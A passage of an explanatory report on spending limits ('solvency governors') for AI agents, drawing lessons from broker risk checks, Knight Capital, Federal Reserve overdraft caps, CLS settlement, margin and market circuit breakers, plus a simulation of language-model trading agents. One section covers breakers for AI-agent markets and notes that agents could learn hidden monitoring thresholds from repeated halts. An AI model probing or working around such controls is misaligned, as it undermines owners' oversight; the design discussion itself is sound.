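A supplier who cannot see an owner's spending limit may be able to ignore it. Trading, payment and settlement systems mostly avoid this problem because the firm that would bear the loss also sets and applies the limit. They are the established systems most similar to a solvency governor, although not all of them check a transaction before it goes through.

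### What a broker must check before an order leaves

US stock exchanges take orders from brokers. A hedge fund that wants to trade quickly can send its own orders to an exchange under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every trade that results. Some brokers once let these orders bypass their systems, which was known as naked access. These brokers could owe money for trades they did not know about, and they had only the customer's assurance that someone was checking the orders.

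The US Securities and Exchange Commission banned this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. In the document that adopted it, the SEC (2010) requires brokers to block several kinds of order before they reach an exchange:

- orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates or orders at an absurd price
- orders in securities that the customer or the broker may not trade
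- orders from people or systems without authorisation

The first item works like the governor's inequality. The broker adds the new order to the customer's existing exposure and rejects it if the total exceeds the limit, then does the same for the firm as a whole. Like a reservation, an order uses up room under the limit as soon as it enters the market, because it could execute at any time.

The thresholds have to cover total exposure because a malfunctioning program can do serious damage with many small orders. The SEC gives the example of an algorithm that repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 a thousand times a second. Each order is worth only $6,000, so no sensible limit on order size would stop it. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A $10 million threshold on total exposure would block the 1,667th order, less than two seconds after the fault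 began.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It cannot leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict, but it may assign some of them to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Almost all of this carries over to agents. The check comes before the action, it covers the total, and the trader cannot change it. Pricing transfers badly. A broker can value a limit order for shares by multiplying quantity by price, but an agent's owner may have to value a year of hosting with an uncertain cancellation fee. The exchange also knows which firm is liable for every order it receives, while a seller who gets an email from an agent may not know who is responsible for it, let alone whether they can pay.

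### Where brokers' controls still fall short

Brokers have had to comply with the rule since July 2011, but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them, still finds gaps. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists the weaknesses its examiners reported in 2026. The list shows how such controls fail, but it doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness, so it can't be used to estimate how common these failures are.

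Some firms relied on several control systems and never considered them together. A customer with a $10 million limit that reaches two exchanges through two systems can send a $6 million order through each. Both orders pass, and the customer's exposure is $12 million. Microsoft found the same fault in TokenOps when two agents kept separate counts against one $2 budget.

Other firms had a sound limit, but staff could raise it during the day without approval or a written reason. Some had no procedure for ensuring that temporary increases ended. This weakness is easy to overlook in a governor for agents. If an operator raises a cap from $5,000 to $50,000 for one large purchase and forgets to lower it, every later check will work correctly but use the $50,000 cap. FINRA recommends a process for approving each increase and restoring the original limit, with regular tests of any software that restores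 it automatically.

Firms also exempted some order types from their price checks, set thresholds that made no sense for their business, or used a vendor's controls without understanding them. In some cases the exchange chose the thresholds without involving the broker. An owner who relies on a model provider's default spending tier makes a similar mistake.

For less certain cases, some firms use a soft block, which holds an order until an employee releases it. In FINRA's better examples, the employee must record why they released the order, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons. This helps guard against reviewers who approve requests out of habit, though it takes even more staff time.

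### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large US broker that also traded with its own money. Its loss on 1 August 2012 is the clearest case of an automated system threatening its owner's solvency within minutes. The loss led to the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

Knight's router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, contained an old function that the firm no longer meant to use. In 2005, Knight moved a section of the router's code and broke this function without noticing (SEC, 2013). In late July 2012, it incorrectly installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and some customer orders then activated the broken function.

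A router often splits a large order into smaller ones, such as ten orders for 100 shares each to fill an order for 1,000. It has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops when the large order is filled. The broken function could not detect that a large order had been filled, so it kept sending smaller ones.

In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, the router sent more than 4 million orders to the market, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares. According to the SEC's order against the firm, it ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost more than $460 million, and within a week it needed a $400 million rescue from outside investors.

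The router's trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Staff could only check the limit manually, by comparing it with the positions on a screen. Knight's other financial controls could not block orders that took the firm over its capital thresholds.

The two sets of positions add up to $6.65 billion, which is an average of about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that rate, different checks would have acted at very different times:

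| Check | When it would have acted | Unwanted positions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Compare shares sent with shares ordered | At the first surplus order | Almost none |
| Enforce the account's $2 million limit | Within about a second | $2 million |
| Enforce a firm-wide limit of $100 million | After about 40 seconds | $100 million |
| Limit the size of each order | Probably never | $6.65 billion |

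The first check would have been the best one, because once the router had bought the 1,000 shares a customer wanted, any further order was wrong, whatever Knight could afford. The SEC faulted the firm for not making this comparison at the last point before orders left for the market. Even a loose cap would have helped. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate the loss under the hypothetical $100 million limit would have been about $7 million.

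A limit on order size would have failed because orders averaged only about 100 shares. A limit on net positions would have been slow to trigger because purchases and short sales partly cancelled out. The difference between them was $350 million, so if both grew steadily, the net position would have taken 13 minutes to reach $100 million.

Knight also had a chance to prevent the failure before trading began. That morning, one of its internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so calling them ignored warnings is perhaps unfair. They still show that a notification achieves little when nobody is responsible for responding to it.

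The Market Access Rule had been binding for over a year by then, and Knight had reviewed its controls, but the review mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. The SEC said that Knight should have asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Similarly, anyone testing a governor should check more than whether a $500 cap blocks a larger request. They should also make the agent repeat a paid call thousands of times, through every account it can use, and see whether anything stops it.

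Both of Knight's missing controls have close equivalents for agents. A gateway can compare a purchase with the task that prompted it, so that an agent asked to rent five machines cannot rent ten. The ledger can include every account the agent can spend from. The comparison is harder for a vague task like "research this topic", which has no obvious end, than for "buy 1,000 shares". An agent's mistakes may also be harder to undo than Knight's, since Knight could sell its unwanted shares on a public market. An owner whose agent has signed fifty unwanted contracts might have to negotiate with fifty suppliers.

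### The Federal Reserve's net debit caps

Banks in the United States make large payments to each other from accounts at the Federal Reserve's regional Reserve Banks. A bank's incoming and outgoing payments rarely match from hour to hour, so the Reserve Banks let healthy banks overdraw their accounts during the day. Transfers over Fedwire, the main system for large payments, are final, so if a bank can't cover its overdraft by the evening, the Reserve Bank may lose the money.

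Since 1985 the central bank has therefore limited these overdrafts. The Federal Reserve (2023) sets the most a bank may overdraw without collateral, its net debit cap, using this formula:

net debit cap = cap multiple × capital measure

For US banks, the capital measure is the capital that regulators count when they judge whether a bank is strong enough. The multiple depends on the bank's category. For a bank with $200 million of capital, the caps are:

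| Category | Multiple | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $0 |
| Exempt from filing | 0.2, up to $10 million | $10 million |
| De minimis | 0.4 | $80 million |
| Average | 1.125 | $225 million |
| Above average | 1.875 | $375 million |
| High | 2.25 | $450 million |

Suppose this bank is in the average category. It starts the day with $50 million in its account and sends $240 million in payments, which leaves it overdrawn by $190 million. Another $60 million payment would take the overdraft to $250 million, $25 million over the cap. The bank can wait for incoming payments, or it may be able to arrange a higher limit in advance by pledging collateral. If it later loses $50 million of its capital, its cap falls to about $169 million.

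An agent's owner could likewise tie the agent's cap to the owner's finances. A cap of 10 per cent of available cash, for example, would fall automatically when the owner ran short of money. Banks report their capital to regulators, who check it, but an ordinary business may have only a bank balance and a list of unpaid invoices. Its estimate of what it can pay will therefore be less reliable and needs a larger buffer.

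These multiples would be dangerous for most owners. A bank in the high category may owe more than twice its capital during the day because it expects other banks' payments to arrive before the day ends. O'Neil's escrow rule forbids counting on such income. The Reserve Banks accept the risk because payments would slow if every bank waited for money to arrive before sending any. They also lend to supervised institutions, and most banks have the much lower exempt cap.

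The cap also does not always stop a bank from exceeding it. The Federal Reserve's (2023) summary of the policy that took effect in July 2023 says that it checks each bank's overdrafts minute by minute, but only after the fact. In the example, the $60 million payment could go through, and the Reserve Bank would find the breach later. An exempt bank may exceed its cap twice in two consecutive two-week periods before its Reserve Bank takes up the matter. A Reserve Bank can monitor an account in real time and reject payments, but it does this for particular banks, such as those that have overdrawn despite a cap of zero.

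Checking afterwards can work for banks because they have reason to comply: the Reserve Bank can demand collateral from a bank that keeps breaking the rules, or stop lending to it. A faulty agent has no such reason to change its behaviour, and contacting its owner the next morning would be too late to recover $50,000 spent in an hour.

Banks also pay a fee of 0.5 per cent a year on overdrafts that aren't backed by collateral. An unsecured overdraft of $100 million that lasts all day costs less than $1,400, but even this small fee gives banks a reason to pledge collateral, because collateralized overdrafts are free. A company could similarly charge its departments for money that their agents reserve and don't use. This might discourage people from giving agents larger reservations than they need, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from hoarding them.

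A limit may also shift risk to others. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges that limiting its own exposure may shift some of the risk to banks and other payment systems. For example, a bank that delays a payment to stay under its cap leaves the recipient short of money. An agent that pays late to protect its owner can likewise leave a supplier short.

### Accounts that reject an overdraft automatically

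In May 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a stricter arrangement for institutions that specialise in payments. These firms often have to reach its payment services through another bank, and many lack federal deposit insurance. The proposal would let legally eligible institutions open a "payment account" with no overdrafts, no other central bank loans and no interest (Federal Reserve, 2026). Account holders could use only payment services that can automatically stop an overdraft.

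Christopher Waller, a member of the central bank's board, had outlined the idea in October 2025. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that payments from such an account would fail once the balance reached zero. Suppose a firm has $10 million in its account and sends $6 million. If it then tries to send $5 million, the system rejects the payment because only $4 million is left. If $3 million arrives later, the balance rises to $7 million and the firm can send the $5 million.

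This works on Fedwire and on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, because both handle payments one at a time. Each system checks the balance, moves the money and makes the payment final in a single process, so no later event can take the money back out of the recipient's account.

The automated clearing house (ACH), which carries most US payroll and many household bills, collects payments in batches and settles them later. Either the payer or the payee can start a payment. An employer pushes wages into a worker's account, while an electricity company may pull the amount of a bill from a customer's account. The receiving bank can return a faulty payment up to two days later for businesses and up to 60 days later for consumers.

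Suppose a payment firm debits $1 million from its customers' accounts in March and sends all of it to merchants the next day. In April, the customers' banks return $50,000 of those debits as unauthorised. The firm's balance was zero, so it is now overdrawn by $50,000, even though its balance covered every payment when it was sent.

The Federal Reserve considered several ways to allow ACH safely and rejected them all:

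| Possible control | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|
| Set money aside when the firm sends a payment | Other banks can still pull money out |
| Require a minimum balance or collateral | Nobody can predict well enough how much others will pull out |
| Warn the firm when its balance is low | A warning does not stop the payment |
| Refuse every attempt to pull money out | Other banks could no longer return faulty payments the firm had collected |

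The last option would protect the Reserve Banks but harm others. If the firm took money from somebody's account without permission, that person's bank would have to refund its customer and then try to recover the money from the firm some other way. The proposal therefore leaves ACH out, despite objections from firms that wanted it for payroll and bills. The central bank may reconsider if its systems gain better controls.

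For agents, this is the most useful of the financial examples because it shows that a prepaid balance limits spending only if nobody can take money from the account later. Subscriptions, saved card details and customer refunds all let somebody else take money after the agent's action has passed its check. An owner who wants a hard limit can give the agent an account that only sends final payments, and handle everything else separately. The drawback is that a payment to a fraudster can't be reversed. Contracts the agent has already signed also remain in force when the account is empty.

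The central bank does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Waller had hoped for a final rule by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *Fed's Waller says central bank moving fast on 'skinny' account*. PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026) reported in mid-September that the proposal had drawn 100 comments. In earlier comments, payment and cryptocurrency firms had mostly asked for more services, and traditional banks for tighter restrictions. Fedwire and FedNow already include automatic rejection, so the undecided question is who may have such an account and on what terms.

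### The three tests at CLS

A currency trade involves two payments, and a bank that pays first may never receive the other payment. This happened in 1974, when German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt after it had received Deutsche marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them dollars. CLS, a specialised bank that opened in 2002, removes this risk by settling both payments at the same moment or not at all.

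Each member has an account at CLS with a separate balance in every currency. Balances may fall below zero during the settlement period, because members pay in the money they owe over several hours. Before CLS settles a pair of payments, it applies three tests to the accounts of both members:

1. The account's total value must not be negative. CLS converts every balance into dollars and applies a haircut, a safety margin that makes debts count for more and holdings in other currencies count for less.
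2. The negative balance in any one currency must not exceed a limit for that currency.
3. The negative balances in all currencies together must not exceed the member's overall limit.

Suppose a member has $68 million and owes euros worth $30 million and yen worth $30 million. With a haircut of 10 per cent, each debt counts as $33 million, so the account is worth $2 million. The limits are $50 million for euros, $40 million for yen and $75 million overall. These figures are invented. Each row of the table starts from this account, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

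| Next pair of payments | Total value | Euros owed | Yen owed | All debts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 in yen, receive 5 in dollars | 1.5 | 30 | 35 | 65 | Settles |
| Pay 14 in euros, receive 13 in dollars | −0.4 | 44 | 30 | 74 | Fails test 1 |
| Pay 12 in yen, receive 12 in dollars | 0.8 | 30 | 42 | 72 | Fails test 2 |
| Pay 18 in euros, receive 18 in dollars | 0.2 | 48 | 30 | 78 | Fails test 3 |

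In the second row, the member agreed on the price months ago and the euro has since risen, so the member pays out more than it receives. A pair that fails a test goes back into the queue, and CLS tries it again after other payments have changed the balances. If the member pays in $10 million worth of yen, for example, the third and fourth pairs can each pass.

The first test guards against a member owing more than it owns. If the member fails, CLS can use its positive balances to cover the negative ones. The second guards against running out of cash in a particular currency, because a large dollar balance doesn't help a recipient who needs yen today. CLS has arrangements with banks that will supply a missing currency, but only up to a certain amount. The third limits the total CLS might have to exchange if the member failed to pay in.

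The third test counts the whole debt, so it would also fix the weakness in Fordefi's daily limit, which barely counts a loan. CLS's first test has the same weakness because it also adds debts and holdings together, so a loan affects the result only through the haircut. An owner whose agents can borrow could copy the two tests by setting one limit on net losses and another on everything the agents owe.

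The queue is also worth copying, because it would have let a second child agent run in Khan's experiment, where the locked version refused it. An owner with balances at several suppliers could also use a version of the second test, because credit with one model provider cannot be used to pay another.

The simultaneous exchange is much harder to copy. CLS can exchange dollars for yen in one step because both are entries in its own books. An agent that buys consulting work or a month of computing has to pay before or after the supplier delivers, so one side always takes a risk. The first test also depends on exchange rates that are available all day, but a half-finished contract has no comparable price, so its owner can only guess what it would fetch.

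### How margin keeps capacity in step with exposure

Clearing houses refuse new business at a limit and also require their members to add money as exposure grows. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract, so each has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other. If one side fails, the clearing house must still pay the other.

It protects itself with two kinds of payment. Variation margin settles gains and losses as prices move, usually at least once a day, so that losses cannot build up unpaid. Initial margin is a deposit against the loss that could occur after a member stops paying and before the clearing house has closed its positions. International standards require this deposit to cover at least 99 per cent of the likely price moves over that period. If price changes follow a normal distribution and are independent from day to day, a simple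 version is:

initial margin = 2.33 × *σ* × √*h* × *V*

*V* is the value of the position, *σ* is the standard deviation of daily price changes and *h* is the number of days needed to close the position. A normally distributed variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose an agent buys futures worth $500,000. Their price typically moves by 1.5 per cent a day, and closing the position would take two days. The initial margin is about 4.9 per cent of the value, or $24,700. The next day the price drops by 4 per cent, and the clearing house doubles its estimate of the typical daily move to 3 per cent.

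| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Initial margin when the agent buys | $24,700 |
| Variation margin after the price falls | $20,000 |
| Extra initial margin for the higher risk | $22,700 |

The owner has to find $42,700 at short notice, although the agent has done nothing since its first purchase. A ledger that charged only the original $24,700 deposit would have badly underestimated the obligation. The charge for such a position needs to include the margin calls that could follow, and the owner has to hold that money in cash. If the owner can't pay, the broker or clearing house closes the position and the loss becomes final.

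Margin calls tend to be largest when markets are turbulent and others need cash too. In January 2021, customers of the broker Robinhood rushed to buy GameStop and a few other volatile shares. Before trading opened on the 28th, the clearing house for US shares asked Robinhood for about $3 billion in additional deposits. It soon reduced the demand to roughly $700 million, which Robinhood paid. Robinhood also stopped its customers from buying more of those shares but let them sell. This restriction in effect allowed only actions that reduced exposure, and it made many customers furious.

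Margin adds money when funds run low, as did the automatic top-ups that defeated the limit on Jenkins's prepaid wallet, but it secures existing exposure rather than paying for new spending. An owner could apply margin to a fleet by requiring a department to deposit more money before its agents take on larger commitments, and halting new commitments if the deposit doesn't arrive.

The formula needs three figures that are often unavailable for agents' obligations. A futures contract has a current price, which gives *V*, and a long price history from which to estimate *σ*. Because these contracts are interchangeable, a clearing house can sell a defaulter's position to many possible buyers and make a reasonable guess at *h*. A hosting contract, by contrast, may be impossible to transfer without the supplier's consent, in which case *h* is the rest of its term.

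Clearing houses also check each firm's legal identity and capital before admitting it as a member, and require it to contribute to a shared fund for losses that exceed a failed member's margin. No such fund covers losses by an ordinary company's agents. The agents' owner can still use margin-style charges for assets with a market price, such as shares, currencies and cryptocurrency. For a contract that nobody else would take over, the ledger has to reserve everything the owner would owe until the contract ends.

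## Market-wide trading halts compared with limits on a single agent

A market-wide trading halt stops everyone at once, including firms that could easily pay for their next trade, whereas exposure limits and margin calls apply to one firm at a time. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, so economists have had much longer to study their side effects than those of controls on AI agents.

### How US trading halts work

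The market-wide halt depends on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds, all relative to the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | What happens | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
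| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Any time |

The 7 per cent halt can happen only once a day. If the index keeps falling after trading resumes, the market stays open until the loss reaches 13 per cent. During a halt, traders can still cancel orders, and the exchange collects new ones for an auction that sets the reopening price.

Each stock also has its own price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down:

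price band = *P* × (1 ± *b*)

A stock can trade only within a set percentage of its average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the limit is 5 per cent above or below that average for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider limits. If a large company's stock has averaged $25, it can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Trading in the stock pauses for five minutes if the lowest asking price falls to the lower limit, or the highest bid rises to the upper limit, and stays there for 15 seconds.

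The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a stock's price reached its band, and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day. A price band works like a spending cap, because it blocks only the trades outside it, while a pause works like a circuit breaker. Only about one in nine of these occasions led to a pause, so blocking a few trades was usually enough to avoid one.

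US exchanges are keeping price bands for night trading but dropping the automatic pause. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major exchanges start trading overnight on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets bands of 20 per cent for most stocks, which stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. A stock's main exchange may still halt trading in it, but trading then cannot resume until the night session ends.

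### Price signals and exposure signals

| | Market-wide halt | Single-stock band and pause | Solvency governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Fall in the index since the previous close | Stock's price relative to its five-minute average | Owner's exposure relative to capacity |
| Who it protects | Investors as a group | Anyone who might trade at a freak price | The owner and, indirectly, the owner's creditors |
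| Who it stops | Everyone | Everyone trading that stock | One agent or fleet |
| What the owner still owes | All loans, open positions and margin calls | All loans, open positions and margin calls | All bills, signed contracts and payments in progress |

A price is a poor guide to whether a particular investor can pay. Someone with $50,000 who borrows $950,000 can buy shares worth $1 million. If those shares fall by 6 per cent, the investor is insolvent, although a 6 per cent fall in the index would not trip the market-wide breaker. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 did not trip it either. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the breaker had tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997.

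A halt can also leave an investor worse off. Suppose someone has borrowed $850,000 to buy $1 million of shares. Trading stops after a 7 per cent fall, when the shares are worth $930,000 and the investor could still repay the loan. If trading resumes with the shares 16 per cent below their original price, they are worth $840,000, and the investor, who had no chance to sell during the halt, is $10,000 short. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026) makes a similar point about contracts that pay out on the result of an event. A halt before the result prevents some late trades, but it does not change what open positions finally pay or whether an account can cover its losses.

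### Why traders may rush towards a threshold

Traders who expect a halt may rush to trade before it and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model of investors who disagree about a stock's prospects. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell as soon as bad news arrives. During a halt they cannot sell, so they might end up owing more than they own. They therefore have to repay their loans before trading stops, by selling shares to pessimists, who pay less.

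For example, optimists might hold 1,000 shares priced at $100 each and owe $50,000. If the remaining buyers will pay only $90, the optimists have to sell 556 shares to clear the debt. If the circuit breaker halts trading at $93, those sales trigger it. The fear of becoming insolvent during a halt is enough to cause a halt.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely and trading increased as the market neared a threshold. But the market only gets close to a threshold after a large fall, when it would probably be turbulent anyway, so the data cannot show how much of the turbulence the breaker caused. In the model, a breaker can help investors overall if they trade mostly on mistaken beliefs, but it hurts them if they trade mostly to share risk.

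Studies of price limits on single stocks disagree. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found much weaker evidence of this at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction, perhaps because traders are not locked in for long. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their upper limits while the whole market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the limit was six times stronger once the index was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt. The sample was small, but it suggests that two limits can reinforce each other.

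In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models investors who may sell because they expect others to. It treats the threshold as the critical choice, because a badly chosen one may cause a run instead of preventing it.

### The halts of 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2026

On 24 August 2015, US stocks fell sharply at the opening, but the S&P 500 did not fall the 7 per cent needed to halt the whole market. The single-stock rules produced nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, about thirty times the daily average for 2025. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, had the worst problems. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. With some funds and shares paused and others still trading,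 they could not do this safely, and many withdrew. Some funds then dropped by 20 per cent or more, although the shares they held had lost much less. Late openings in many shares contributed too, but the pauses show how stopping one market can damage another that depends on it.

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. On the second day, the fall reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

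The gap of only 2 percentage points between the thresholds was probably the worst part of the design. The gap in the US is 6 points. After the first halt, traders knew that a further 2-point fall would stop them trading until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Shanghai shares lost more than a fifth of their value that month, but roughly half of that loss came after the breaker was removed, so the halts did not cause the whole slump.

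The US breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The index never fell as far as 13 per cent, so there was no second halt like China's. It closed below the 7 per cent threshold on three of the four days, so the halts did not reverse the decline. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, and the SEC (2022) made the rules permanent. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, was less convinced, and told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction as the index approached the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts. Four days are too few to settle whether the halts helped, and nobody can observe the same days without a breaker.

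South Korea has had far more halts. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) lists thresholds of 8, 15 and 20 per cent, with 20-minute halts at the first two. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that a halt on 6 November, three minutes into the trading day, was the tenth that year. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where ordinary news moves prices more. By that standard, Korea's first threshold may be too tight for 2026, though it is wider than the American one.

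### Price bands in a simulated market of AI traders

The price bands may also miss crashes that AI traders cause. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three language models what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. Two models always sold, and the third sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole position.

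They then simulated an hour of trading with 400 agents that followed these answers and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below the share's true value. The table shows the average deepest fall for DeepSeek-based agents after a false report and after a large sell-off by someone else.

| Control | False report | Outside sell-off |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
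| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with US price bands and pauses | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents frozen for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with a position cap, stopped after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |

The US rules did not pause trading after the false report in any of 300 runs, which covered all three models and fleets of 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the band moved down with it. The pauses did help in the outside sell-off, where they removed more than half of the damage the agents added.

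The 3 per cent loss limit is the control most similar to a solvency governor, because it depends on each owner's loss. It stopped the agents from deepening the outside sell-off. After the false report, it sometimes took effect too late, because many agents sold before any of them had lost 3 per cent. The market still crashed in 6 per cent of those runs.

This limit stopped agents without selling their shares, which mattered a great deal. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an order to sell after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own loss limits, so they sold too.

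Freezing agents after a sharp fall worked best, but it caused false stops. In an hour without a shock, it halted DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The simulation favours holding on in one respect, because the share's true value stays at $100 in the main tests and the price always recovers. Wang and Saxena also tested a true report that lowered the value by 8 per cent. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, while agents with both controls kept it close to that value. An investor with no debts would have been better off holding, but one who had borrowed 95 per cent of the price would have been insolvent even if the market adjusted calmly.

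### Would an agent rush to spend its budget?

An agent with a budget of its own has little reason to rush its spending. If it has $100 and spends $60 today, it has $40 left tomorrow, whatever other agents do. This changes if unused money expires. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies, which lose most unspent money at the end of the year, spend about five times as much in the last week as in an average week. The computer projects they bought in that week were also of lower quality. An agent that tries to complete as much work as possible might similarly rush to spend what remains of its budget before a monthly reset.

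A shared budget gives agents a reason to reserve money before they need it. Suppose two agents share $100 and each needs $60, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The afternoon agent can guarantee its money only by reserving $60 at the start of the day, which leaves too little for the morning agent. As reservations use up the budget, every agent has more reason to reserve early, which uses it up faster. This would be a magnet effect without any price movement.

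Three experiments come close to testing this question, but none does. Lin and colleagues asked models whether they could finish within a budget, but used recordings of runs that had no budget, so the answers could not change what the agents did. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that web-searching agents used their tool calls more effectively when shown a running count of how many remained, but each agent had its own allowance. Wang and Saxena told their simulated agents about a limit of 600 shares, but the agents held only 300. The prompts did not mention trading pauses, so the agents could not rush to trade before one.

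To test this directly, researchers could give each of several groups of agents a shared budget, show the balance to only some groups, and compare how early the agents reserve money. Agents that can't see the balance would have no signal to rush, but they might start work they can't afford to finish. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to let agents see the balance but limit how much each can reserve and for how long.

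### Breakers for markets of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with each other. Its main concern is that many limited agents could together match a human at almost any task and do harm that nobody foresaw. The proposal does not cover whether an agent's owner can pay.

The breaker would monitor the market for volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a rapid rise in the number of new tools agents create. It would start with local measures, such as higher fees or fewer permitted calls for the agents involved. If those were not enough, it could pause all non-essential activity in the market. Full activity would resume once people had examined and classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

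Using several signals fits the market evidence. Chen also argues against relying on price alone and recommends looking for direct signs of disorder. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the monitoring details secret from agents, which should weaken the magnet effect because agents can't rush to act before a threshold they don't know. But they could learn the approximate threshold from repeated halts. They would also see a sudden rise in fees as a warning that a full pause might follow, much as traders in China saw the first halt as a warning of the second.

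The rule for restarting is harder to defend. A US halt at 7 per cent normally ends after about 15 minutes, whereas this pause would last until the investigation ended. In Chen and colleagues' model, investors sell before a halt because they cannot adjust their positions during it, so a longer and less predictable halt should make them more eager to sell beforehand. Waiting for a person to find the cause makes sense when only one faulty agent is halted, but in a market of thousands the healthy agents would have to wait too. A compromise would be to reopen the market at a fixed time and keep only the suspected agents halted.

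"Non-essential" also needs to be defined before an emergency occurs. Refunds, wages and payments for delivered work should continue, because withholding them spreads the problem to people outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and report no tests, so these are questions for a later design.

### When many governors stop at once

A solvency governor protects its owner partly by withholding money that others may be expecting. Suppose company A owes B $50,000, B owes C $50,000 and C owes D $50,000, all due today. B and C have no other money. If A's governor halts all payments after a false alarm, B and C cannot pay either, and $50,000 of withheld money leaves $150,000 of bills unpaid. The governors at B and C have worked correctly, since neither company has the money. A could have avoided this with a governor that blocked new commitments but still paid bills that were already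 due.

Stopping many traders at once can remove a market's buyers. Wang and Saxena's freeze worked well partly because it applied only to the agents, while the traders who bought cheap shares kept trading. When the researchers halved those traders' buying power, the outside sell-off deepened from 9.2 to 18.4 per cent, even without any agents. If many of the buyers were agents with governors, a fall that used up their capacity could have the same effect.

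A mode that permits only actions that reduce exposure carries a similar risk. For an owner who holds shares, reducing exposure usually means selling. If a thousand governors switch to this mode together, their agents may all try to sell, with none of them buying. The rule is sensible for a single small owner, whose sales hardly move the price. An owner with a large position, or one whose agents run on the same model as many others, should assume it will be selling into a falling market and should set aside more money for the wind-down.

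Crashes are less likely when agents act at different times. When each of Wang and Saxena's agents had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs instead of all of them, but with 600 agents it still did so in 97 per cent. Owners could similarly avoid resetting budgets or restarting agents at the same hour, but this cannot make up for a shortage of buyers.

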